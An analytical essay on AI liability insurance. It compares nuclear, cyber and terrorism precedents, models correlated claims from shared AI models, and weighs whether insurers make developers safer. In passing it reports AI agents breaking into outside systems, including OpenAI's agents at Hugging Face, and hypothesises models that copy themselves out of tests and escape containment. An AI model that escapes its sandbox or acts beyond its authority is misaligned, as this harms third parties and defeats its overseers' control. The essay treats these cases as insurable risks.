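Nuclear insurance is Trout's best example of accurate pricing. He says that insurers' premiums in 1981 implied one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study (the Rasmussen Report) had estimated one in 20,000. Trout calls the gap "two orders of magnitude", although it is a factor of 50. He says later evidence showed that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

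The 1981 figure comes from Chernick and colleagues, who worked backwards from premiums much as Denenberg had. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of commercial insurers, charged $1 million to $1.75 million a year to insure a reactor against property damage, up to $300 million. About 70% of the premium was available for claims, and about 75% of past claims costs came from a full-limit loss. This gives a yearly chance of a full-limit loss between one in 571 and one in 327. After adjusting for interest, refunds and other complications, and comparing the result with liability premiums, Chernick and colleagues settled on about one in 400, with extremes of one in 750 and one in 200.

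Those reactor premiums were between 0.33% and 0.58% of the limit. The 6% to 10% that insurers quoted to Trout for frontier AI is at least ten times as high, for a limit that might also be $300 million. Reactors were easier to insure, because about 70 were operating and could share the cost, and there were more than 500 reactor-years of experience.

That experience included Three Mile Island, which makes the 1981 estimate less impressive. Large commercial reactors of the common American type had run for 416 reactor-years by then, with one accident that ended a reactor's working life, so anyone could have estimated the risk by dividing one by 416. The insurers had also paid for the accident and could adjust their prices before Chernick and colleagues examined them. The accident also supplied the full-limit loss used to calculate the 75% figure.

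The two estimates also cover different events. The Rasmussen figure was the chance of a core melt, while Chernick and colleagues estimated the chance of an accident bad enough to close a reactor permanently. The Rasmussen team assumed that accidents causing major damage to a reactor were much more likely than the ones it studied. Chernick and colleagues offered several explanations for the gap, including a biased government estimate and a missing component in their own model of premiums. The gap was still hard to dismiss, because they calculated that the Rasmussen probability would justify a liability premium of about $12,700 a year, while insurers charged $380,000 on average.

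Denenberg's figures provide a fairer test because they date from 1973, before the accident. Liability claims from Three Mile Island were settled for $25 million. Wood compares the chance of a loss of that size according to each source:

| Source | Chance of a loss like Three Mile Island, per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Insurers' premiums in 1973 | 1 in 1,060 |
| Rasmussen Report, 1975 | 1 in 33,000 |
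| What had happened by 1979 | 1 in 500 |

Judged against one accident in the first 500 reactor-years, the insurers' estimate was too low by a factor of two and the government's by a factor of 66. One accident can't establish the true rate, but it is strong evidence against the government's estimate. At the government's rate of one in 33,000 reactor-years, the chance of such an accident in that period would have been only 1.5%, compared with 38% at the insurers' rate of one in 1,060. The insurers had no useful claims record and relied on judgment, as AI underwriters do now, yet they came much closer than a detailed engineering study.

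The later evidence that Trout cites is weaker. It is an NRC staff report that Taylor (1992) sent to the commission's chairman in *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident*. The staff studied near misses from 1969 to 1990 and estimated how likely each was to end in core damage. They found that the total of these estimates had fallen substantially since the 1970s, and credited better equipment, training and oversight after Three Mile Island. They trusted the trend but warned that the absolute level had "large uncertainties". The report doesn't mention insurers, so the claim that it proves them more accurate is Trout's own inference.

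If anything, the record of the 1980s suggests that one accident per 400 reactor-years was too high an estimate for the period after 1981. Chernick and colleagues expected about 75 reactors to be running in 1982. At that rate, 75 reactors would have about 1.7 accidents on average in nine years, with an 18% chance of having none. The fact that none happened isn't strong evidence, but it fits Taylor's account of reactors becoming safer while premiums still reflected the 1970s.

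Experts also disagreed about what the true rate had been. The NRC (1982) told its licensing boards about an analysis of near misses that put severe core damage at 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years, or between one in 590 and one in 220. This is close to the insurers' implied rate. According to an NRC (1983) memorandum, the industry-run Institute of Nuclear Power Operations replied that the estimate was 30 times too high, which would make the rate between one in 18,000 and one in 6,700. The institute counted the expected benefits of repairs made after the accidents, which may be reasonable for predicting the rate in the 1980s but not for judging premiums in the 1970s.

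Trout has better evidence that nuclear insurers could tell safe customers from dangerous ones. American Nuclear Insurers inspects reactors and adds surcharges for those it considers riskier. Its ratings correlate with the NRC's reports and with the industry institute's safety index, which is usually private. However, Chernick and colleagues thought that liability premiums differed mostly because of a plant's size and the number of people living nearby. Those factors affect the cost of an accident more than its likelihood.

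Unlike AI insurers, nuclear insurers also sold commercial liability cover through a single pool, so no rival could win a customer by underestimating the danger. The pool has barely raised its maximum cover in real terms since 1957, which suggests that it is confident about pricing a modest share of the risk but not about taking on more.

### Cyber insurance

The cyber market resembles AI insurance more closely, with competing insurers and a risk that changes every year. In 2017, the NotPetya malware attack spread around the world and cost insurers about $3 billion. American cyber insurers paid 32.4% of their premiums in claims that year, less than in previous years. Trout takes this as a sign that they had priced such attacks well. Even among the insurers that wrote the largest and most complex policies, only the worst-hit 5% paid more in claims than they collected in premiums between 2015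 and 2017, and most of those recovered within a year or two.

A loss ratio of 32.4% could also mean that the price was too high. Trout gives a target range of 40% to 60% and says lower ratios suggest overpricing. Customers paid about three dollars for each dollar of claims, so anyone who used the premiums to estimate the danger would have overestimated it.

Many of NotPetya's costs also fell outside the cyber market. The drug company Merck, for example, claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies, and its insurers fought the claim in court for years. Trout notes elsewhere that ordinary insurers in the 2010s were caught off guard by cyber losses they hadn't realized their policies covered. So cyber insurers had a good year partly because victims claimed on other kinds of policies. If a faulty AI model causes a wave of claims on general liability policies in 2027, the loss ratio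 of specialist AI insurers could look just as healthy.

The bigger problem is that no cyber catastrophe has yet reached the scale that insurers worry about. Trout collects estimates of one, including $30 billion of insured losses in the United States, ten times those from NotPetya, for an event expected once in 250 years. Suppose an insurer's routine claims use 35% of its premiums each year, and it also has a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe that costs 20 times its yearly premiums. Its expected loss ratio is 55%, but it will report 35% in almost every year and has about a 90% chance of getting through a decade without a catastrophe. Its first ten years would probably look the same if it had ignored the catastrophe when setting its price. Insurers also keep their loss ratios down by excluding or limiting cover for the worst scenarios, as Trout acknowledges.

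Cyber loss ratios jumped in 2020 and 2021, and insurers quickly raised their premiums. Both have since returned to roughly their earlier levels. Trout argues that criminals exploited public fear and the sudden move to remote work during the pandemic, so he counts the losses as a failure to foresee a pandemic rather than a failure to price cyber risk. There is good evidence that attacks surged, but counting the losses this way removes the market's two worst years from its record. The pandemic explanation also fits poorly with the French figures for medium-sized companies, whose loss ratio didn't jump until 2022.

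Insurers can collect the right total in premiums and still misprice individual customers. Trout concedes that loss ratios are weak evidence of whether insurers charge careful companies less than careless ones. He describes an argument by the researchers Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that insurers will struggle to do this for AI developers and will rely on crude measures, such as a company's size and the industries it serves. Premiums would then depend on how much AI a company sells and hardly at all on how safe it is. Trout thinks crude prices would still be useful because he believes competition makes developers release products too quickly and too widely.

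### Terrorism and pandemics

Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, then the most expensive event in insurance history. Insurers and reinsurers lost much of their capital and quickly excluded terrorism or charged more to cover it. The premium per dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

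Neither price can have been a good estimate of O'Hare's risk. The chance of an attack on the airport didn't become 275 times as high in a few weeks, although insurers had good reason to think they had underestimated it. Much of the price increase probably reflected insurers' depleted capital and their fear of an ambiguous risk. Companies have since developed terrorism models, and insurers now vary their prices at least by industry, but underwriters still have little confidence in the models. Government support for the market in several countries also makes its prices harder to interpret.

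How insurers fared in the COVID-19 pandemic depended on the kind of policy they sold. Life insurers study past epidemics and model the extra deaths a new one could cause, and European rules require them to hold capital for those deaths. They came through the pandemic fairly well, according to Trout. Insurers that sold business interruption cover, which replaces income when a company has to close, had much heavier losses. They hadn't expected governments to shut down whole economies for months. Many also thought their policies excluded pandemics, but courts disagreed.

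Trout concludes from these cases that insurers do well with "known unknowns", which they recognise but can't measure precisely, and fail with "unknown unknowns", which they never considered. He adds that governments and markets missed the same dangers, so insurers may be no worse than anyone else. His employer, AIUC, would benefit if policymakers trusted insurers to price AI risk, though he says the company didn't fund the research.

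His examples don't fit the distinction well. Insurers knew about terrorism long before 2001, and Trout reports that they had already paid for attacks costing hundreds of millions of dollars, without much reaction. They missed the danger of an attack a hundred times as expensive. The business interruption insurers who thought they had excluded pandemics also knew about the danger, but they mistakenly trusted the wording of their policies. Recognising a danger was therefore not enough in either case. Life insurers and the nuclear pool had recognised their dangers and also built them into their prices and capital before the loss.

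Trout's distinction is also easy to apply after insurers lose heavily on a danger, because one can always say that they hadn't really considered it. Applying it before a loss would be more useful, and AI provides a chance to do that.

### Which AI dangers are insurers pricing?

Insurers have recognised most of the AI harms that people discuss, but they have put a price on far fewer of them.

| AI harm | Do insurers recognise it? | Do they price it? | Nearest precedent |
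|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice, defamation or copyright claims involving one customer's system | Yes | In AI policies, but not in silent cover | Routine cyber attacks |
| A fault in one model that harms many customers at once | Yes | Rarely, and some AI policies exclude it | Terrorism before 2001 |
| AI agents that break into other companies' systems | Widely only since July 2026 | Only in a few new policies, if at all | Business interruption in the pandemic |
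| Crime or accidents that AI makes more common under ordinary policies | Partly | Usually only after claims rise | Cyber claims in 2020 and 2021 |

Insurers are most likely to set accurate prices for the risks in the first row. Claims are moderate in size, similar cases arise without AI, and an insurer that charges too little will find out within a few years. Even for these risks, the record of cyber insurance suggests that the market's average price will be more accurate than its prices for individual customers.

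Insurers know the danger of a fault in a shared AI model, and several exclude it for that reason. But most AI risk is still in silent cover, which Trout and colleagues describe as "unpriced, invisible, and potentially destabilizing". The same description would have fit terrorism cover in 2000. Insurers have discussed silent AI for years, so they know more about this danger than they did about September 11 beforehand, but that knowledge hasn't changed the price of policies whose premiums include no charge for AI.

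Rogue AI agents are the hardest to classify. AI researchers had warned for years that a system might attack computers outside its test, but the underwriters who answered the Lloyd's survey in 2025 were mostly thinking about bad advice and system failures. Cowbell's new policy mentions agents that exceed their authority. A price for that cover would show that one insurer has now considered the risk, but not that it had estimated the chance well, because the claims record is only months old.

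The losses in the last row may surprise insurers more than the others, because they needn't involve a customer that uses AI. A fraud insurer could face more claims because criminals have started cloning executives' voices, and a malpractice insurer could face more because patients increasingly arrive after following a chatbot's advice. Neither insurer would have sold an AI policy or asked its customers about AI. Cyber insurers were in the same position in 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic caused many of their extra claims.

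## Can private insurers cover losses on the scale of frontier AI?

Insurers most want to exclude AI harms that could hit thousands of customers at once. Better risk estimates alone wouldn't make these harms insurable, because an insurer also needs enough money to pay all the claims together.

### One fault and a thousand claims

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, and each has a 1% chance of a $10 million claim in any year. Expected claims are $100 million a year, whether or not the firms' accidents are related. If the accidents are independent, the standard deviation of the total is about $31 million, and claims should exceed $190 million about once in 300 years. If all 1,000 firms use one AI model and a fault in that model causes every claim, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing in a given year and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. The standard deviation is then about $995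 million.

Insuring more customers helps only if their accidents are independent. If 100,000 firms shared one fault, the standard deviation of total claims would still be almost ten times expected claims, and a bad year would cost $1 trillion.

The insurer needs capital for the bad year, and its customers pay for that capital. Suppose its office costs are $12 million, commissions and taxes take 20% of the premium, and investors want 20% a year before tax on their money, as in the earlier chatbot example. Suppose also that it is willing to fail no more than once in 300 years. Since the shared fault happens once in 100 years, the insurer must be able to pay the full $10 billion. In millions of dollars, with P for the total premium and K for capital:

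0.8P = 100 + 12 + 0.2K

0.8P − 12 + K = 10,000

In the upper equation, the premium left after commissions and taxes equals the sum of expected claims, office costs and the investors' return. In the lower equation, the capital plus the premium left after all expenses pays every claim in the bad year. The insurer needs about $8.3 billion of capital and $2.2 billion of premium.

Most real markets would fall in between. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of AI model deployments. The middle row of the table therefore shows a case where about 800 of the firms are split evenly among three models. Each model has an independent 1% chance of a fault that harms all its users, and the remaining firms have independent accidents.

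| What the firms rely on | Standard deviation | Claims the insurer must be able to pay | Capital | Premium per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated systems | $31 million | $190 million | $80 million | $160,000 |
| Mostly three models | $460 million | $2.7 billion | $2.2 billion | $680,000 |
| One model | $995 million | $10 billion | $8.3 billion | $2.2 million |

Expected claims are $100,000 per firm in every row, but the premium rate rises from 1.6% to 22%. Few firms would pay 22% of the limit each year to insure against a 1% chance of a loss. The calculation overstates the problem for a large insurer, which can use the same capital to back home and shipping policies that are unlikely to produce big losses in the same year. Interest on the capital would also lower the premium.

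An insurer could instead ignore the connection between its customers, hold $80 million and charge $160,000. In 99 years out of 100 it would have no claims, make a profit of $116 million and look like the best-run insurer in the market. In the other year it could pay its customers only about two cents for every dollar it owed them.

A fault in a shared model might harm only some of its users, and the developer might fix it within days. But claims can arrive together for other reasons. One court ruling could make thousands of firms liable for something they all do, and Trout and colleagues worry about failures that emerge when many AI agents interact. Covering several developers may not spread an insurer's risk very widely. Anthropic tells investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its own business, according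 to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). If shareholders then sued the directors of several AI companies, one developer's accident would lead to claims on the others' policies.

Reinsurers usually manage large losses by covering unrelated risks in different places, since a hurricane in Florida doesn't make an earthquake in Japan more likely. But businesses in Florida and Japan may use the same AI model, so one failure could cause losses in both places. CSIS argues that reinsurers' usual pooling would not work for such a failure, which it compares to terrorism or a pandemic.

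### How much cover could the market supply?

Trout doesn't expect insurers to supply much more than $500 million of catastrophe cover to any one developer. Trout and colleagues think private insurers together could bear an AI catastrophe costing the low tens of billions of dollars, although it would strain them.

These figures are compatible because they measure different things. If a faulty model cost 2,000 firms $10 million each, the $20 billion loss would be spread over 2,000 policies and probably dozens of insurers and reinsurers. A $20 billion policy for the developer would put the same loss into one contract, and each insurer would have to decide how much it was willing to lose on a single customer.

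| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $50 million | The largest limit that Munich Re or AIUC offers one customer |
| $300 million | OpenAI's reported cover for emerging AI risks |
| $500 million | Roughly the most that Trout expects insurers to supply to one developer |
| $1.5 billion | Anthropic's copyright settlement |
| Low tens of billions | An AI catastrophe that would strain private insurers, according to Trout and colleagues |
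| $32.5 billion | What the September 11 attacks cost insurers |

A loss of $20 billion or $30 billion would be a small share of the capital of all the world's reinsurers, which brokers estimate at several hundred billion dollars. But that capital also backs cover for hurricanes, earthquakes and everything else they insure, and they won't risk most of it on one new danger. The September 11 attacks cost an amount in this range, and insurers responded by excluding terrorism or charging far more for it. Even if insurers could pay for one AI catastrophe, they might not offer the same cover the following year.

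Trout and colleagues describe larger disasters, such as a collapse of critical infrastructure or an attack with biological weapons, as almost uninsurable by private markets. They expect governments to provide most of the cover, with private insurers paying the first part of the loss.

### Anthropic's warning to investors

In its IPO prospectus, published on October 26, 2026, Anthropic warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity or expertise to provide enough cover for the harm a catastrophic AI incident could cause. It adds that it may be unable to insure some AI liabilities on commercially reasonable terms, "or at all". National Law Review and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* both quote the passage.

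Companies have good reason to list remote dangers in a prospectus, because shareholders may sue over one that was left out. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies planning to go public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. The warning is therefore weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. It is better evidence about the insurance market, where Anthropic is one of the biggest potential customers, although Anthropic doesn't say in the quoted passage whether any insurer has refused to cover it.

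Anthropic says insurers are short of both capacity and expertise. These shortages need different remedies. Better data on AI accidents could improve insurers' expertise, but it would add to their capacity only indirectly, by persuading them and their investors to commit more money.

The prospectus also discloses uncapped indemnities, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Because these promises to cover other companies' losses have no cap, no policy limit is certain to match them. Sellers adds that insurance didn't fully pay for the $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which suggests that insurers may have paid part of it. Anthropic also warns in its risk summary that its contracts and insurance "may be insufficient", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

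OpenAI has made no comparable public statement. It confidentially submitted a draft filing for its share sale in June, according to Law360's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans*, so outsiders can't read the risks it lists. OpenAI has since postponed the sale. Its president, Greg Brockman, thinks the company will be ready to go public in 2027, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Russian trade site Sostav in *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*.

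Insurance usually lets a small company pass a risk to a much larger one, but Anthropic is richer than most insurers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the filing as listing $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. A policy with a $500 million limit would protect less than 0.4% of that. If none of that money were already committed, Anthropic could pay for an accident costing tens of billions more easily than the insurance industry could. But the post also quotes Wall Street Journal reporting that Anthropic owes around $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel. If an accident also drove customers away, victims might have to compete with cloud companies for the remaining money.

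### The case that cover in the billions is out of reach

George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies want to buy billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Hindustan Times also reports estimates from specialist AI insurers that the developers' potential liabilities run to tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Those insurers benefit if customers think the danger is large. But Testudo doesn't accept developers as customers, so Lewin-Smith isn't advertising a product when he says the cover they want doesn't exist.

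Few people dispute that private insurers don't offer cover on this scale today. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's insurance brokerage, agrees that there is too little capacity for the risks of the AI boom but says "that is changing". It is harder to say whether insurers could ever offer it.

Private insurers may be unable to cover the largest losses from frontier AI, partly because nobody knows how large those losses could be. One of the nine tests of insurability is that the largest possible loss is manageable. Insurers can limit what they pay, but a limit they can afford may cover only a small fraction of the harm. For example, $10 billion of new capital would cover only 1% of a $1 trillion accident.

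Insurers also can't rely on their usual way of entering a new market, which is to sell policies with low limits, collect claims data and raise limits as their estimates improve. Trout and colleagues themselves say this won't work for AI, because models change faster than the data accumulate.

Deliberate attacks are also hard to insure. Insurers can ask a developer to install safeguards, but they can't control the criminals who try to get around them. Insurance may even attract criminals, a problem economists call third-party moral hazard. A ransomware gang, for example, may demand more from a company it knows has cyber insurance. Trout and colleagues concede that insurers will always struggle to control or price criminal misuse of AI.

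Nuclear insurance is a discouraging precedent for the hope that insurers will raise their limits as they gain experience. American insurers have inspected reactors for decades and have a long record of how they fail, yet the maximum liability cover their pool sells hasn't kept up with inflation since 1957. Lack of data can't be the whole explanation. Government arrangements for larger nuclear accidents may be part of it, since they reduce the need for the private pool to grow.

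### The case for limits in the billions by 2030

Trout and colleagues predict that businesses could buy explicit AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030, if insurers work together to make AI agents easier to insure. They have a business interest in this prediction, since AIUC sells such cover. The coauthors include people from the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon, but coauthors don't necessarily endorse every claim.

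The billions would come from a "coverage tower", which is a stack of policies from different insurers. Each policy starts to pay when the loss exceeds the combined limits of the policies below it. Twenty insurers with limits of $50 million each could build a $1 billion tower for one bank. Insurers already build towers for other risks. For the forecast to come true, far more companies would have to sell AI cover than do so today, though no single company would have to promise a billion dollars.

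A tower solves the problem of insuring one large customer, but not many customers with the same fault. If 1,000 banks each had a $1 billion tower and relied on the same model, insurers could owe up to $1 trillion for one failure. Trout and colleagues would, for now, exclude failures of the underlying model. That exclusion makes limits in the billions by 2030 look much more plausible, because the remaining losses are closer to independent. But the forecast could come true while the correlated losses stayed uninsured.

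To cover those losses as well, insurers would need to know which customers depend on which models. A catastrophe model is a computer simulation that combines this kind of information with a list of possible disasters, such as a three-day failure of one provider, and estimates what each would cost the insurer. Suppose the insurer in the first example learns that all its customers use one model, and replaces two-thirds of them with similar firms that use two other models. Each firm's risk stays the same, but the capital the insurer needs falls from $8.3 billion to about $2.8 billion. Insurers could also pay for research into ways to stop failures from spreading. Trout and colleagues suggest "circuit-breakers" that would halt AI agents when something goes wrong on a large scale.

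They would also like insurers to pool their records of AI incidents, citing the Closed Claims Project as a precedent. That project used malpractice insurers' data to find out why patients were injured under anaesthesia. Its findings led to new safety measures that helped reduce deaths sharply, while premiums fell and insurance became easier to get. This is good evidence that sharing claims helps both insurers and customers. But anaesthesia accidents injure one patient at a time, so the project never had to deal with thousands of claims from one cause.

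The timetable is the weakest part of the forecast. CSIS estimates that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and 2030 is about four years away. Insurers also have a reason to wait for others to contribute data first, because a shared database is useful only after many companies have contributed, and a company that contributes nothing may still benefit. Trout and colleagues acknowledge both obstacles and hope that government will require companies to report severe incidents.

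Hunton's lawyers are also fairly optimistic about insuring losses short of a catastrophe. In Bloomberg Law, they list severe AI accidents that insurance might cover, including an agent that makes unauthorised transactions, a robotic system that injures workers and a cyberattack that spreads through a shared supplier. Ordinary AI losses are hard to separate from correlated ones. The cyberattack, for example, could cost insurers $50 million or $50 billion, depending on how many companies use that supplier.

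Trout and his coauthors suggest that developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If five developers each put in $10 billion, the mutual could pay a $50 billion claim, far more than Trout expects ordinary insurers to offer. But it would spread one developer's loss among its rivals, so the AI industry would still bear all of it. Five members are also too few for the law of large numbers to help much, and their models may share faults because the developers build them in similar ways.

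### Borrowing from bond investors

Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from outside both the AI and insurance industries. An insurer, or a mutual owned by AI developers, arranges for a separate company to sell bonds to investors such as pension funds. The company keeps the investors' money in safe assets and pays them interest, plus an extra return funded by the insurer. If a defined disaster happens before the bonds mature, some or all of the money goes to the insurer. Otherwise, the investors get it back.

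Suppose a three-year bond raises $500 million, and investors have a 2% chance each year of losing all of it. Their expected loss is $10 million a year, and they might accept an extra return of 7%, or $35 million a year. An insurer that had to hold $500 million for this risk alone would need to earn $100 million a year for its own investors, at the 20% return assumed earlier. Bond investors can accept less because each can put a small part of a large fund into the bond. The insurer can also count on the money because the bond raises it in advance, whereas a reinsurer might be unable to pay after a disaster.

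Catastrophe bonds are hard to design for AI liability because the event that triggers payment is hard to define. A bond that pays according to the insurer's actual claims would be a poor fit, because those claims can take up to ten years to settle and the bond matures after three. A bond could instead pay when something measurable happens, such as a named model being offline for more than 72 hours, and investors and insurers would then know within days whether it had been triggered. But a model that stayed online and gave dangerous medical advice for six months could cause billions of dollars of claims without triggering the bond. A developer that sponsored the bond might also be able to trigger it by keeping its own model offline.

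Catastrophe bonds appeal to investors partly because hurricanes have little effect on share prices, but an AI catastrophe would probably lower them. In the worst case that Trout and colleagues describe, a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage costs the American economy several trillion dollars over five years, as insurers withdraw cover, businesses stop adopting AI and investors pull out. Investors in an AI catastrophe bond would then lose money on the bond and their shares at the same time, so they would want a higher return than on a hurricane bond with the same chance of loss. Trout and colleagues mention catastrophe bonds only as an idea worth exploring.

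### Harm that money can't repair

Insurance can pay to replace a destroyed factory, but for a death it can only pay the damages that courts award to the victim's family or estate. Even that becomes impossible when enough people die. If criminals used an AI model to start a pandemic that killed a million people, and the developer owed $10 million for each death, it would owe $10 trillion, more than any developer, insurer or group of reinsurers has. If everyone died, nobody would be left to claim or pay damages. Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against human extinction, and Hunton's lawyers write that insurance may be largely irrelevant to harm on the scale of civilisation.

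Premiums therefore leave out most of the danger that people fear from frontier AI. Suppose one developer has a 1% chance each year of an accident that costs $500 million. A second has a 0.5% chance of the same accident and a 0.5% chance of causing the $10 trillion pandemic. If both buy a $500 million limit, the insurer expects to pay $5 million a year for each and has no financial reason to charge them different premiums. The expected harm is $5 million a year from the first developer and about $50 billion a year from the second.

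Raising the limits to $20 billion would make the difference visible. The insurer would still expect to pay $5 million a year for the safer developer, but about $102 million for the other. The $102 million is only 0.2% of the expected harm, but the gap would give the insurer a strong reason to find out which developer was which. Whether private insurers can offer billions of dollars of cover therefore affects how much anyone can learn from the price, as well as how much victims receive.

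Trout and colleagues also suggest that insuring smaller accidents related to extinction might help control the risk of extinction. For example, an insurer that covered break-ins by escaped AI agents would charge a developer more if its agents kept escaping, and the weakness that let them escape might one day cause something much worse. Like Weil's proposal to charge developers for near misses, this works only if small accidents of the same kind happen first.

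## Does insurance make AI companies more careful?

Raising a developer's premium whenever its agents escaped would reduce the danger only if the developer responded by containing them better. Insurance can also make a company less careful, an effect called moral hazard. Either effect changes the risk that the insurer is trying to price.

### Insurers as private regulators

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers do much the same work as a government regulator. To price a policy, an insurer has to work out how harm happens, decide which precautions are worthwhile and check whether customers take them. Supporters of this view use examples, collected by Trout, of insurers writing safety codes, auditing customers, paying for safety research and lobbying for stricter laws.

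In 2022, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued against the view that insurance generally makes policyholders more careful. Critics point to insurers that charged too little to win customers, failed to cooperate with each other, or helped policyholders avoid liability by meeting requirements only on paper and hiding information. Supporters and critics agree that insurance sometimes reduces harm but disagree about how often.

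The clinic chain with the chatbot shows what an insurer can do to influence a customer. With full cover at a flat premium, the clinics had no reason to pay $8,000 a year for a nurse's spot checks, which halved their 2% chance of a $1 million claim. The insurer could respond in several ways:

- It could set a deductible. The checks lower the clinics' own expected costs by 1% of the deductible, so they would pay for themselves only if the deductible was above $800,000. The insurer would then pay less than $200,000 of a $1 million claim.
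- It could charge according to risk. Under the earlier formula, the premium would be about $30,300 without the checks and $16,000 with them. The clinics would save $14,300 by spending $8,000, provided the insurer could tell whether the checks happened.
- It could inspect the clinics to find out. But the $16,000 premium includes only $1,200 for claim handling and office costs, and one visit could use that up.
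- It could make the checks a condition of cover. Clinics that secretly stopped would save $8,000 and have a 2% chance of a claim that the insurer might refuse to pay. Stopping would be a bad bet if the insurer discovered the lapse after at least 40% of claims.
- It could refuse to insure them. This only works if the clinics need the policy, for instance because their landlord requires it.

### What insurance can improve on

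Trout's test starts with an uninsured company. If that company knows its risks and pays for all the harm it causes, it already takes every worthwhile precaution, so an insurer can at best undo the moral hazard that its own policy creates. Insurance therefore reduces harm only if the company's incentives were already distorted and the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

The clinics illustrate this. Suppose that some clinics know the true odds and others think their chatbot is five times as safe as it really is. The overconfident clinics believe the checks would save them only $2,000 a year, so they wouldn't pay $8,000 for them. The table shows the expected harm to patients each year:

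| Clinics | No insurance | Insurance at a flat premium | Insurance with a discount for verified checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know the true odds | $10,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Think the chatbot is five times as safe | $20,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |

Insurance makes patients safer only in the bottom row, and only when the insurer verifies the checks. The overconfident clinics are also the least likely to buy a policy. They expect to lose about $4,000 a year, so they see little reason to pay $16,000 for one unless a law or a business partner requires it.

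Besides overconfidence, Trout lists distortions such as having too few assets to pay for a disaster, hoping for a government rescue, competing so hard that safety suffers, and employing managers who expect to leave before any rare accident happens. He thinks insurers are better than most companies at planning for rare disasters, partly because regulators force them to. European insurers, for example, must hold enough capital to survive a year so bad it should happen only once in 200 years. Trout doesn't try to measure how much harm insurers could prevent, so his test is better for identifying promising cases than for predicting results.

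### Everyday mistakes

Trout expects insurance to do little about the ordinary errors of AI products. A chatbot that makes up fewer facts attracts more customers, so developers spend heavily on accuracy whether or not they have insurance. He makes a partial exception for businesses that buy complex AI systems and can't judge how safe they are. An insurer's certificate could help them choose, but companies are already starting to sell this service, so he sees little reason for governments to intervene.

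This argument is weaker when the victims aren't customers. An employer may stay loyal to a hiring tool that wrongly rejects good applicants, because it never finds out how good they were. Wolf River Electric, the solar company suing Google over false search results, wasn't paying for those results. Trout answers that companies can learn from the regular bills that frequent small accidents produce. But many of these victims can't prove what happened or don't sue, so neither the company nor its insurer gets a bill.

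### Developers and rare disasters

Trout sees much more room for insurers to improve how developers prevent rare disasters that hurt outsiders. The year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he published the example of a model that copies itself out of a test and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

Customers don't reward a developer for preventing a disaster that may never happen, and a developer that slows down to prevent one may lose its place in the market. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites reports that developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on controlling superhuman AI. He also cites a survey published in 2024, in which 70% of machine learning researchers said safety research should get more priority. Fewer of them said "much more" when the question's examples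 included biased AI, which suggests they were most worried about neglect of catastrophic risks. This is decent evidence that developers do too little, but it doesn't show that competition is the reason.

The overconfident developers Trout has in mind estimate the average risk correctly but believe that their own is lower. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%, and a developer could accept that estimate and still think its own models are the safe ones. An underwriter who covered several developers would notice that they can't all be safer than average.

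The number of developers matters too, even if all of them mean well. Suppose each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe to release. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 23% with five developers and about 40% with ten. An insurer that applied one standard to all of them could stop any that misjudged, although a mistake in the standard would affect every developer.

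Premiums alone probably wouldn't make AI companies much more careful. A developer that bought $500 million of cover at 8% would pay $40 million a year. A 25% discount for good safety would save it $10 million, or about 0.2% of the more than $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024, according to an estimate Trout uses. No developer would delay a release by a month to save $10 million if the delay cost it $200 million in sales. Trout argues more generally that an accurate premium equals the losses a company already expected, so it doesn't change the incentives to race.

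Trout puts more hope in safety work that insurers pay for themselves. For example, if a $100 million research project would save each of five developers $30 million, none of them would pay for it alone, but an insurer that covered all five would save $150 million. This works best if one insurer covers most of the industry, because otherwise some of the savings would go to its rivals. He therefore favours a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, but doubts that one will form unless governments require developers to have catastrophe cover.

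Refusing to insure a careless developer would be a stronger threat than raising its premium. Trout says that developers practically need general liability and cyber policies to sell to large businesses, so an insurer could demand safeguards as a condition of those policies. The threat is much weaker for catastrophe cover, which developers already do without.

### How cyber insurers did as regulators

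The best evidence against relying on insurers to make AI companies more careful comes from cyber insurance. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) draw on more than two decades of it and conclude that insurers' efforts did little to reduce customers' overall exposure to cyber risk.

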